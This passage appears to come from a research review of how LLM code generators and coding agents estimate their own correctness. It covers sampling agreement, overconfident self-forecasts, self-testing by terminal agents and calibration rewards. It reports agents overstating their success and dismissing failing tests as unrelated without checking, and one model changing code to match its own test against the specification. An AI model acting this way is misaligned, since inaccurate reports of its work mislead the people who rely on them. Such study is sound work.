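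The guarantee covers how often the model produces a certain behaviour, not whether that behaviour is correct. If 90% of the programs a model writes share the same misreading, the system will confidently return a wrong program and the bound will still hold. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) aims for a guarantee closer to what users need by limiting the share of returned programs that are wrong, assuming new tasks resemble those used to set the rule.

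If two programs differ on a fraction δ of inputs, m random test inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)^m. For δ = 1%, that is 37% with 100 inputs and 0.7% with 500. But inputs written by the model are not random, and they may leave out the same cases its programs mishandle, such as empty lists.

The method also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. If a task accepts any ordering of a list, correct programs can end up in different groups. Even when there is only one correct output, exact matching can split a majority because some programs differ on a single edge case, so *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) selects the program that agrees most with the others across all outputs. *Functional Entropy* (2026) has a language model judge whether two programs are equivalent, which avoids running them but loses the evidence that running them would provide.

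### Incoherence and its bound

Disagreement between programs can also provide a lower limit on how often a model is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define two probabilities for a given task. Let P₁ and P₂ be two programs drawn independently from the model, X a random input from a chosen distribution, and f the correct function:

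error: E = Pr(P₁(X) ≠ f(X))

incoherence: I = Pr(P₁(X) ≠ P₂(X))

Estimating E requires f, but estimating I only requires running the programs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, they can't both match f, so at least one is wrong. The probability of a disagreement is therefore no greater than the probability that P₁ or P₂ is wrong, which in turn is no greater than the sum of the two separate probabilities:

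I ≤ Pr(P₁(X) ≠ f(X)) + Pr(P₂(X) ≠ f(X)) = 2E

Both programs come from the same model and prompt, so both terms equal E, and therefore E ≥ I/2. The paper sometimes calls incoherence itself a lower bound on the error, but the theorem only proves that half the incoherence is a lower bound.

The ten programs above show why the factor of two matters. On [4, 9, 9], six programs return 4 and four return 9, so two random draws disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The probability is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 on [8, 5, 6, 1] and 0 on [1, 2, 3], so the average incoherence is 0.22. The error rates on the same inputs are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.17. Incoherence is higher than the error but less than twice as high. A user who doesn't know which group of programs is correct can conclude only that the error is at least half the incoherence, or 0.11.

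If each input has one correct output, any disagreement proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong, so the method raises no false alarms. Valentin and colleagues tested how many errors it catches, using 16 models available in 2025. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmark's test inputs. Among tasks where a model made errors, its programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. When the programs never disagreed, the average error fell from 30% to 19% on MBPP and from 11% to 5% on HumanEval.

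Ranking the models by how many tasks showed no disagreement gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. Valentin and colleagues conclude that incoherence can replace reference solutions for comparing models. It is less reliable for measuring how much two models' error rates differ. On HumanEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was 1.2 times that of Claude 4 Opus, but its incoherence was 4.4 times as high.

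### What the samples cost

The number of programs determines most of the cost. These are Valentin and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o on all 426 MBPP tasks:

| Programs per task | Total cost | Tasks with errors that showed disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.87 | 0% |
| 2 | $1.76 | 40% |
| 10 | $8.81 | 72% |
| 50 | $43.95 | 81% |

Sampling a second program exposes many errors. Going from ten programs to fifty raises detection by nine percentage points but costs five times as much. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81% at almost the same cost, although some of the gain may come from new errors that the randomness caused. Using 10,000 test inputs instead of 100 increased detection from 68% to 74% without requiring more programs.

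Functional clustering with 100 programs and 50 inputs would take 5,000 short runs, which is manageable for contest problems. That many runs are harder to justify when a single attempt takes an agent hours. Wei and colleagues started with small models and called a larger one only when the small models' test results and agreement were poor, which used 64.9% less computing than sampling one large model throughout.

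### Errors that most samples share

Comparing programs sampled from one model cannot reveal an error that they all share, however many are sampled. Suppose a fraction e of the programs give a wrong output for some input, and let incoherence be the probability that two randomly sampled programs disagree on that input. If the wrong outputs are all different, two programs agree only when both are right, so the incoherence is 1 − (1 − e)². If the wrong outputs are all the same, it is 2e(1 − e), which is zero when every program is wrong.

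| Share of programs that are wrong | Incoherence, all errors different | Incoherence, all errors identical |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

If a model's wrong programs all make the same error, functional clustering assigns 90% confidence both to a task the model gets wrong 90% of the time and to one it gets right 90% of the time.

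Programs sampled from the same model often fail in the same way. Wei and colleagues had two small models, GLM4-9B and Qwen3-8B, each write six programs per easy LiveCodeBench problem. Among the problems where at least three of the six programs failed, five or six shared the same wrong behaviour in 31% of cases for GLM4-9B and 49% for Qwen3-8B.

Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to detect by counting agreement. In Valentin and colleagues' HumanEval results, disagreement exposed 92% of the tasks with errors for the small Llama 3 8B, but only 30% for Claude 4 Opus and 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Some of this gap may come from ambiguous tasks, where a model is marked wrong if it consistently interprets the task differently from the benchmark. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models more generally. Larger models made far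 fewer inconsistent errors, but they repeated the same error across samples at least as often as smaller models did.

Outside code, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Each question has only four options, so wrong answers coincide more easily than the outputs of faulty programs do.

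Sampling from different models helps because they often make different mistakes. When Wei and colleagues took three programs from each of their two small models, the share of problems with five or six identical wrong programs fell to 6%. With thresholds set to accept only 5% of wrong answers, Qwen3-8B alone kept 40% of its correct answers, and the pair kept 72%. Pooling two models may also explain part of the LiveCodeBench result for functional clustering. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku each supplied half the programs, so no group could pass the strict threshold of 0.57 without programs from both.

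Even different models share more errors than expected by chance. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 problems and took a majority vote on each output. Combining five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was below 30% of the expected gain.

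*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, coding agents wrote the programs using different models and three programming languages, and 48 versions passed an initial screening. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which adding another model does not make clearer.

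## Coding agents asked to predict their own success

A coding agent may spend many minutes reading files, editing code and running commands to fix one bug in a large project. Repeating that work fifty times to see how often the results agree would take far more computation than asking the agent to estimate its chance of success. An estimate made before the work could help a user decide which tasks to delegate. A low estimate during the work could be a reason to stop, and estimates made afterwards could help decide which patches (sets of code changes) a person should read.

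*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts at all three points with GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have replaced these models, but studies from late 2026 still find overconfidence.

### What each forecaster could see

The researchers drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task involves 107 lines of code across four files, and tests decide whether a patch works. For each task, one agent wrote a patch and another agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success:

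P(IS) = Pr(an agent running on model M succeeds at task t | information I)

"IS" stands for "I succeed". The forecasters could read files and search the project's history, but they could not change anything or see test results. They differed in their information and their prompts:

- Before the work, the forecaster had only the task description and the original code.
- During the work, it had the record of the working agent's steps so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. The prompt asked whether the approach was sound and whether the agent seemed confused.
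- After the work, it had the task description, the patch and the patched code.
- In a variant of the final review, it had the same information, but the prompt told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

### Forecasts far above the success rate

After the agents finished their work, their average forecasts were about 2 to 3.5 times their true success rates. The table compares each model's forecasts with the share of its patches that worked.

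| Model and true success rate | Forecast | Mean | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
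| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

The models were overconfident more often than underconfident. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for tasks the models failed put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for tasks they succeeded at put it below 30%. The Brier skill score is negative for every combination of model and method, from about −0.3 for Claude's search for bugs to −3.5 for Gemini's forecasts before the work, which means that using each model's overall success rate as the forecast for every task would have been more accurate.

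Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own work by having GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so favouritism can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

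### Less information, slightly better ranking

For all three models, forecasts made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than ordinary reviews of the patch, even though a reviewer can look for specific mistakes in the patch and a forecaster can only judge how hard the task looks.

The evidence for this difference is weak. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, the intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of the differences is statistically significant. Forecasts made before the work did better for all three models, but if each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen one time in eight. The results do show that access to the patch brought no large benefit.

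Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer and distracts from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the browser's underlying software. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

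### Confidence during the work

The forecasts fell as the work went on. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the midpoint and 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. GPT's average fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

This growing doubt did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones, as average confidence in the two groups never differed by more than five percentage points. A rule that stopped a run when confidence dropped would have ended successful runs about as often as failed ones. Claude's confidence even fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints.

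Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a different pattern on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of real software issues. They asked ten OpenAI and Claude models to predict their own success after every tool call, with up to 70 calls per task. All the Claude Sonnet models started overconfident and became more confident as they worked. Their AUROC rose early because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they went on to solve, then fell as their confidence slowly grew on tasks they failed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and only four models ranked tasks significantly better at the end than at the first step. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the rest.

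Different prompts may explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent about its own chances of success, while Kaddour and colleagues asked for an assessment of a partial record and mentioned signs of confusion. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), which also found inflated confidence, suggests that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it.

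In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), where agents act in a physical or simulated environment, most models first predicted near-complete success, but their forecasts moved closer to the actual result as they worked. Their judgments after the task were more accurate than their forecasts, but their confidence also rose, leaving an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.09 and 0.35.

### Does asking for bugs improve the ranking?

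Telling the reviewer to look for bugs gave the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for every model. One patch that failed, for the online catalogue OpenLibrary, added a book identifier to a list of fields. The ordinary reviewer called this consistent with the existing code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

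When most patches fail, lowering every forecast by the same amount reduces ECE without changing the ranking, so a lower ECE does not establish that the reviewers found more real bugs. To separate bug detection from a uniform drop in forecasts, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted the bug-finding forecast from the ordinary one for each patch, then averaged the differences separately for working and failing patches.

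| Model | Drop for working patches | Drop for failed patches | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

GPT lowered its forecasts for successful and failed patches alike. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for failed patches, and their AUROC rose, but these differences could be due to chance. Searching for bugs cost $0.52 per patch, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

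Platt scaling, the recalibration method from the studies of single functions, did better for GPT. It reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, but their AUROC stayed at 0.58. If the scores of working and failed patches follow bell curves of equal width, keeping the better-rated half of the patches would raise the share that work from 35% to only about 40%. The rescaled forecasts are accurate enough to estimate how many of 100 patches will work, but someone still has to check nearly all of them to find the ones that work.

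*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same limit on two benchmarks of shorter programs, where recalibration greatly reduced the Brier score but left skill close to zero.

Two other studies suggest that prompts demanding more criticism often make reviewers more likely to reject code, whether or not it is faulty. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six reviewers rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. The share of faulty programs they accepted fell only from 1.0% to 0.8%. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a reviewer that caught a missing feature without any test results, but only through a general tendency to reject patches, including correct ones. When given the result of a failing test, it rejected the faulty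 patch for the right reason and accepted the correct ones.

### From forecasts to decisions

Barkan and colleagues also asked models to predict their success on the 1,140 Python tasks of BigCodeBench before attempting them. They turned off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before giving its forecast. Every model in the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to rank tasks better. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend, and several of their models ranked tasks better than most Claude models did.

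To find out whether forecasts lead to good decisions, the researchers offered each model a sequence of nine contracts. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and a model could decline any contract. Half of the tasks were ones that every model had solved in earlier tests, and the other half were ones that every model had failed. Expected profit per contract was therefore

profit = 0.5 × (share of solvable tasks accepted) − 0.5 × (share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

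Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does accepting at random. A perfect forecaster earns $0.50 per contract.

The models mostly made sensible choices given their own forecasts, accepting contracts when their confidence was above a fairly stable level. They lost money because the forecasts were too high. After each accepted contract, they saw whether the program had worked, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1 still accepted nearly every contract and earned about zero throughout. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose.

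Sonnet's AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts. The model already ranked the tasks better than chance, but the ranking was of little use while it accepted almost every offer. Correcting overconfidence can therefore help a model that has some ability to rank tasks. The experiment may overstate how well models rank tasks in practice, because it left out tasks of intermediate difficulty, which some models solve and others fail.

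In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote algorithms and predicted a range for each one's score before the evaluation. Depending on the setup, 32% to 61% of scores fell inside the predicted range, and most of the others fell below it. The predictions did not improve during a run, even though the agents had a history of their earlier ones. Removing the prediction step did not make the results worse.

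### Forecasts by late-2026 models

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. The benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Scores run from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimated ceiling. Fourteen models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted each task eight times. Each model then read the log of its own run and forecast its score on hidden cases, giving a median and a range that should contain the score 80% of the time.

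All fourteen models were overconfident, by an average of 21 points. The error was smallest for Beam 1.0, at 13 points, and largest for Gemini 4 Argon, at 40. The 80% ranges contained the true score in only 55% of runs, and in 44% the score fell below the range. Scores were low partly because the researchers built the benchmark without tasks on which leading agents already did well. Overconfidence tends to be greatest on hard tasks, so the error may be smaller in ordinary work.

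The agents' main mistake was to expect their solutions to work nearly as well on the hidden cases as on the examples they had. Final solutions scored 18 points higher on the examples, but the agents expected a gap of only 5.5 points. The prompt had included a note about the difference between the two sets and a question about the main risk.

Their forecasts were more useful for ranking. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast out of eight gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given over a random one. Picking by the measured score on the examples gave 50%. Forecasts that are much too high can therefore still help a user choose among several attempts, though measured scores are a better guide.

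*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that longer reasoning had almost no effect on how far agents overestimated their scores, while more information about the task reduced the error. Agents' optimism about quality did not extend to speed in *AgentTime* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks. Most of their forecasts were too long. Sol's median forecast was 15 minutes, and its median run took 6 minutes.

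Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether ten recent models could judge finished code. They paired each faulty program with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request, so the judging models could not rely on the request's difficulty. The judging models were right 53% of the time. Seven of them, including Claude Opus 5.5, accepted 77% to 95% of the faulty programs. The three GPT models were stricter, but they rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

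For yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC has a simple form:

AUROC = (1 + share of correct programs accepted − share of faulty programs accepted) / 2

The largest difference between the two shares was 0.15, so no reviewer had an AUROC above about 0.58, the figure for GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews on SWE-bench Pro. The test was hard because an agent had already submitted the faulty programs as finished, but these are also the errors that a final review needs to catch.

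### A small model that predicts failing commands

A second model can also look for signs of trouble in the agent's text, without asking for a forecast. Grotov and Malykh (2026), in *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, adapted a technique called speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them, to save time. In their method the large agent writes as usual, and the draft model Qwen3-4B reads the result and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. If q is the draft model's probability for a token given the preceding text, the token's surprisal is

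s = −log q

The system also records how spread out the draft model's probabilities are and how far the actual token is from the draft model's top prediction. It summarises these values over the agent's last three steps, separately for reasoning and for actions, and a logistic regression turns the summary into a probability. Failing steps tend to have more uncertainty than usual in the reasoning but less in the action, so averaging the two together would cancel part of the signal. The system does not need access to the agent's own probabilities.

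The method has a narrower target than those in the studies above, predicting only whether the agent's next command will run without an error. Such a command can still make the wrong change. Grotov and Malykh trained the draft model on 10,000 recorded runs of Qwen3-Coder-480B on software issues. They tested it on held-out runs, on SWE-bench Verified and on DA-Code, a data analysis benchmark with different tools.

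| AUROC for predicting a failed command | Held-out runs | SWE-bench Verified | DA-Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Draft model without training | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Agent's token probability, latest step | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Trained draft model | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Agent's token probabilities, whole run | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The last row uses a method from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), which extracts many features from a run instead of a single average. It performs best but needs probabilities that many providers hide. The draft model lost little accuracy on new types of task, but it lost more when the agent changed. Its AUROC on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.69, compared with 0.76 after training on Claude's own runs. All these figures come from single training runs without confidence intervals.

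Grotov and Malykh then used the score to block risky commands and make the agent replan. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of failed commands fell from 21% to 15% and token use fell by 14%, but the agent solved only 44% of tasks instead of 49%. On DA-Code, command errors fell from 14% to 6%, while task success barely changed, from 64% to 63%. Some blocked commands would have worked, and replanning does not always lead to a solution. Error messages can also help an agent find its mistakes, which may be another reason preventing errors did not raise success.

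Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted whether an agent would succeed at a whole task from the model's internal activations at each action. They tested three small open models on shell commands, database queries and Python problems. A probe trained on these activations had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for average token probability. The tasks allowed at most ten turns, far fewer than a large software project needs.

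### Rewarding calibrated forecasts in training

Current training methods may encourage overconfidence. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

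R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The model gets its highest average score by stating its true chance of being right, and it scores more by choosing answers more likely to be right. If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, stating 30% confidence scores 0.09 on average, while stating 90% scores −0.27.

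The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. Under this rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers to hard questions. Under the Brier rule, the honest 50% answer earns 0.25 on average, and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

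Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Compared with ordinary training, the new reward reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with ordinary training. On unfamiliar datasets, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.21. Recalibration alone could not have produced the improvement in AUROC. The evaluation covered question answering and mathematics but not coding.

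*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) extended the idea to agents by scoring the agent's confidence at every step against the run's final outcome. The tests covered simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping, but again no coding. In live training on the household tasks, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and task success did not drop.

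On recorded runs, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85, but run length explains part of that gain. Long runs are more likely to fail, and a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. Hathidara therefore also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The trained agent could often predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one. If the same holds for code, such training would help a user more with deciding which tasks to delegate than with choosing between two patches for the same bug.

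## Terminal agents that test their own finished work

A terminal agent types commands into a computer's command line, so it can run a program it has just finished and see the result. Most of the forecasters in the previous section had no such evidence. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much this evidence helps. They ran ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work with hidden tests. The agents almost always checked their work, but when the checks found no errors, the solution was correct only about half the time.

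### Replaying a run to its first complete solution

The final result of a run says little about the quality of the checking, because by then the agent may have repaired its errors. Luo and colleagues therefore graded the first complete solution, as it stood before the agent checked it. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the researchers processed the roughly 2,670 runs as follows:

1. Three language models read the record of the run and located the command that completed the first solution.
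2. The same models classified the first round of checks after that command as exposing an error, exposing none or giving no usable result.
3. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on the result.
4. They compared the official grade with the outcome of the agent's own checks.

One task was to complete a proof that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers in Coq, a language whose compiler checks proofs. GLM-5.2 filled in the missing steps and compiled the file, but the compiler rejected one step. This version also failed the official tests. GLM-5.2 then corrected the step, compiled the file without errors and passed the tests. The compiler can conclusively check a proof, but for most tasks the agent has to devise its own test.

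The language models that labelled the runs had no access to the official grades. Luo and colleagues compared the models' labels with hand-checked labels for 20 runs, and each model got all the labels for a run right in 77% to 87% of cases. A majority vote settled 96% of the runs, but some errors must remain.

Two labelling rules affect the results. A round of checks counted as exposing an error if the output plainly showed one, even if the agent overlooked it. A narrow check, such as confirming that a file exists, counted as finding no error if it passed.

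### What the checks caught

The table gives averages across the ten models. A "clean check" is a round of checks that exposed no error.

| Measure | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98% to 100% |
| Wrong solutions whose error the checks exposed | 61.43% | 49% to 72% |
| Correct solutions with a clean check | 90.25% | 87% to 93% |
| Error reports that were right | 92.65% | 85% to 99% |
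| Clean checks that were right | 51.52% | 30% to 67% |
| Detected errors that the agent repaired | 49.36% | 24% to 76% |

Treated as a yes-or-no confidence score, these checks have an AUROC of about (1 + 0.90 − 0.39) / 2 = 0.76. The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's study reached at most 0.58. Those reviewers had a harder test, but running the code probably explains part of the difference.

Stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors, probably because their remaining errors are subtler. GPT-5.5's checks caught 50% of its wrong solutions, while the small Qwen3.5-9B's checks caught 70%. But stronger models were much better at fixing the errors they detected. GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of the errors it caught, and Qwen3.5-9B fixed 24%.

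Across the models, the repair rate correlated with final success at 0.98. Part of this correlation is automatic, since every repaired solution also counts as a final success. But the work agents do after a first solution still matters a great deal, as average success rose from 31.93% for first solutions to 57.34% at the end of the runs.

### Why a clean check was right only half the time

A check that passes 90% of correct solutions and catches 61% of wrong ones may sound more reliable than 52%. The low figure comes from the low base rate, since most first solutions were wrong. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a solution with a clean check is correct:

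Pr(correct | clean) = c × b / (c × b + m × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate and c is the share of correct solutions with a clean check, 0.9025. The share of wrong solutions with a clean check is m, or 1 − 0.6143 = 0.3857, ignoring the fewer than 1% of checks that gave no usable result. With the measured base rate of 31.93%, the formula gives

0.288 / (0.288 + 0.263) = 52.3%

The reported 51.52% is slightly lower because it is the average of ten separate rates. It implies a base rate of about 31%. The table shows the same check applied to 1,000 solutions at two base rates.

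| Out of 1,000 first solutions | Base rate 31.93% | Base rate 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, clean check | 288 | 632 |
| Wrong, clean check | 263 | 116 |
| Correct, error reported | 31 | 68 |
| Wrong, error reported | 418 | 184 |
| Share of clean checks that are right | 52.3% | 84.5% |
| Share of error reports that are right | 93.1% | 73.0% |

A clean check multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by c/m, which is about 2.3, whatever the base rate. Odds of 0.47 to 1 become 1.1 to 1, and odds of 2.3 to 1 become 5.5 to 1. As the base rate rises, error reports become less reliable because more of them are about correct solutions. The individual models follow this pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 got 49% of its first solutions right, and 67% of its clean checks were right. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 12% and 30%.

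The 84.5% figure holds only if the check stays the same. Stronger models miss more of their own errors, so the figure is somewhat optimistic. With GPT-5.5's rates and a base rate of 70%, a clean check would be correct about 81% of the time.

The base rate also depends on the software that connects the model to the terminal. Luo and colleagues used a simple program called Terminus-2. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that switching from OpenAI's Codex program to Terminus-2 lowered the same model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closed the gap. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% with Codex in September 2026. That figure is for final solutions, but a check that finds no errors probably deserves more trust on these tasks than the average suggests when it comes from such a system.

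Official tests can be wrong too. The audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in the previous version of the benchmark. According to the Terminal-Bench (2026) release notes, the instructions for one task specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests required Spark SQL. An agent could have followed the instructions, correctly checked its own work, and still failed the task. Version 2.1, which Luo and colleagues used, corrects these defects.

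### Tests that repeat a misreading

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, found agents writing tests based on their own misreading of the task. The researchers studied nine recent models on 69 long software projects, where each step built on the agent's own earlier code. While implementing an email command in one project, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of the command's arguments to match a test it had written, although the official specification in its workspace gave the correct order.

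Agents that passed a step had often checked their work against something they had not written. On a task about encrypted connections, a successful Claude Opus 5.5 run built an existing suite of conformance tests and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failed Gemini 4 Argon run tested its code only against one other program.

Zeng and colleagues also examined the agents' final reports. Steps that an agent called complete without mentioning a shortcoming failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. For Claude Opus 5.5, such steps failed 26% of the time, compared with 43% for all its steps. For Grok 4.7, the figures were 82% and 86%.

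Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, found that agents' own tests were even weaker evidence. They had ten agents extend a software feature over several stages, without telling the agents whether earlier stages had passed the hidden tests. The table shows how often the new behaviour passed those tests.

| Previous stage | All stages | Stages that ended with a passed self-test |
|---|---|---|
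| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

The outcome of the previous stage changed the success rate by almost 48 points, while a passed self-test added only one or two points. After a failed stage, agents overlooked the earlier error about 95% of the time, so they wrote new tests for code built on that error.

Failed self-tests were also poor evidence that the code was wrong. Stages that ended with a failed self-test still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time, but error reports in Luo and colleagues' study were almost always right. The difference probably comes from timing. Luo and colleagues recorded the first round of checks, before any repair, whereas Wang and colleagues recorded the last test before the agent stopped, when it had already fixed the failures it took seriously. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failed test, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated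 or as already present before its changes. It had confirmed this by running the test on the original code in only 23 of those cases.

### Learning from a stronger model's checks

Luo and colleagues also tried to train better checking. The usual way to teach a small model from a stronger one is to have the stronger model solve tasks and train the small model to imitate the whole record. The small model then sees checks of the stronger model's solutions, which contain different errors from its own. The researchers instead changed models halfway through each task:

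1. The small model, called the student, works until it has a complete solution.
2. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, takes over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution against the task's requirements, repair any defect and check again.
3. The researchers keep the run only if the final result passes the official tests, and they delete the special instructions from the record.
4. They train the student to reproduce GLM-5.2's part of the run. The student's own part serves only as context.

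The student's solution was sometimes correct, so the examples also included work that needed no repair. Each student trained on about 7,500 examples. The table compares this method with imitation of whole runs on the same number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether the training carries over to another kind of work.

| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Whole-run imitation | Checks of own solutions |
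|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Terminal-Bench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Terminal-Bench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| | SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

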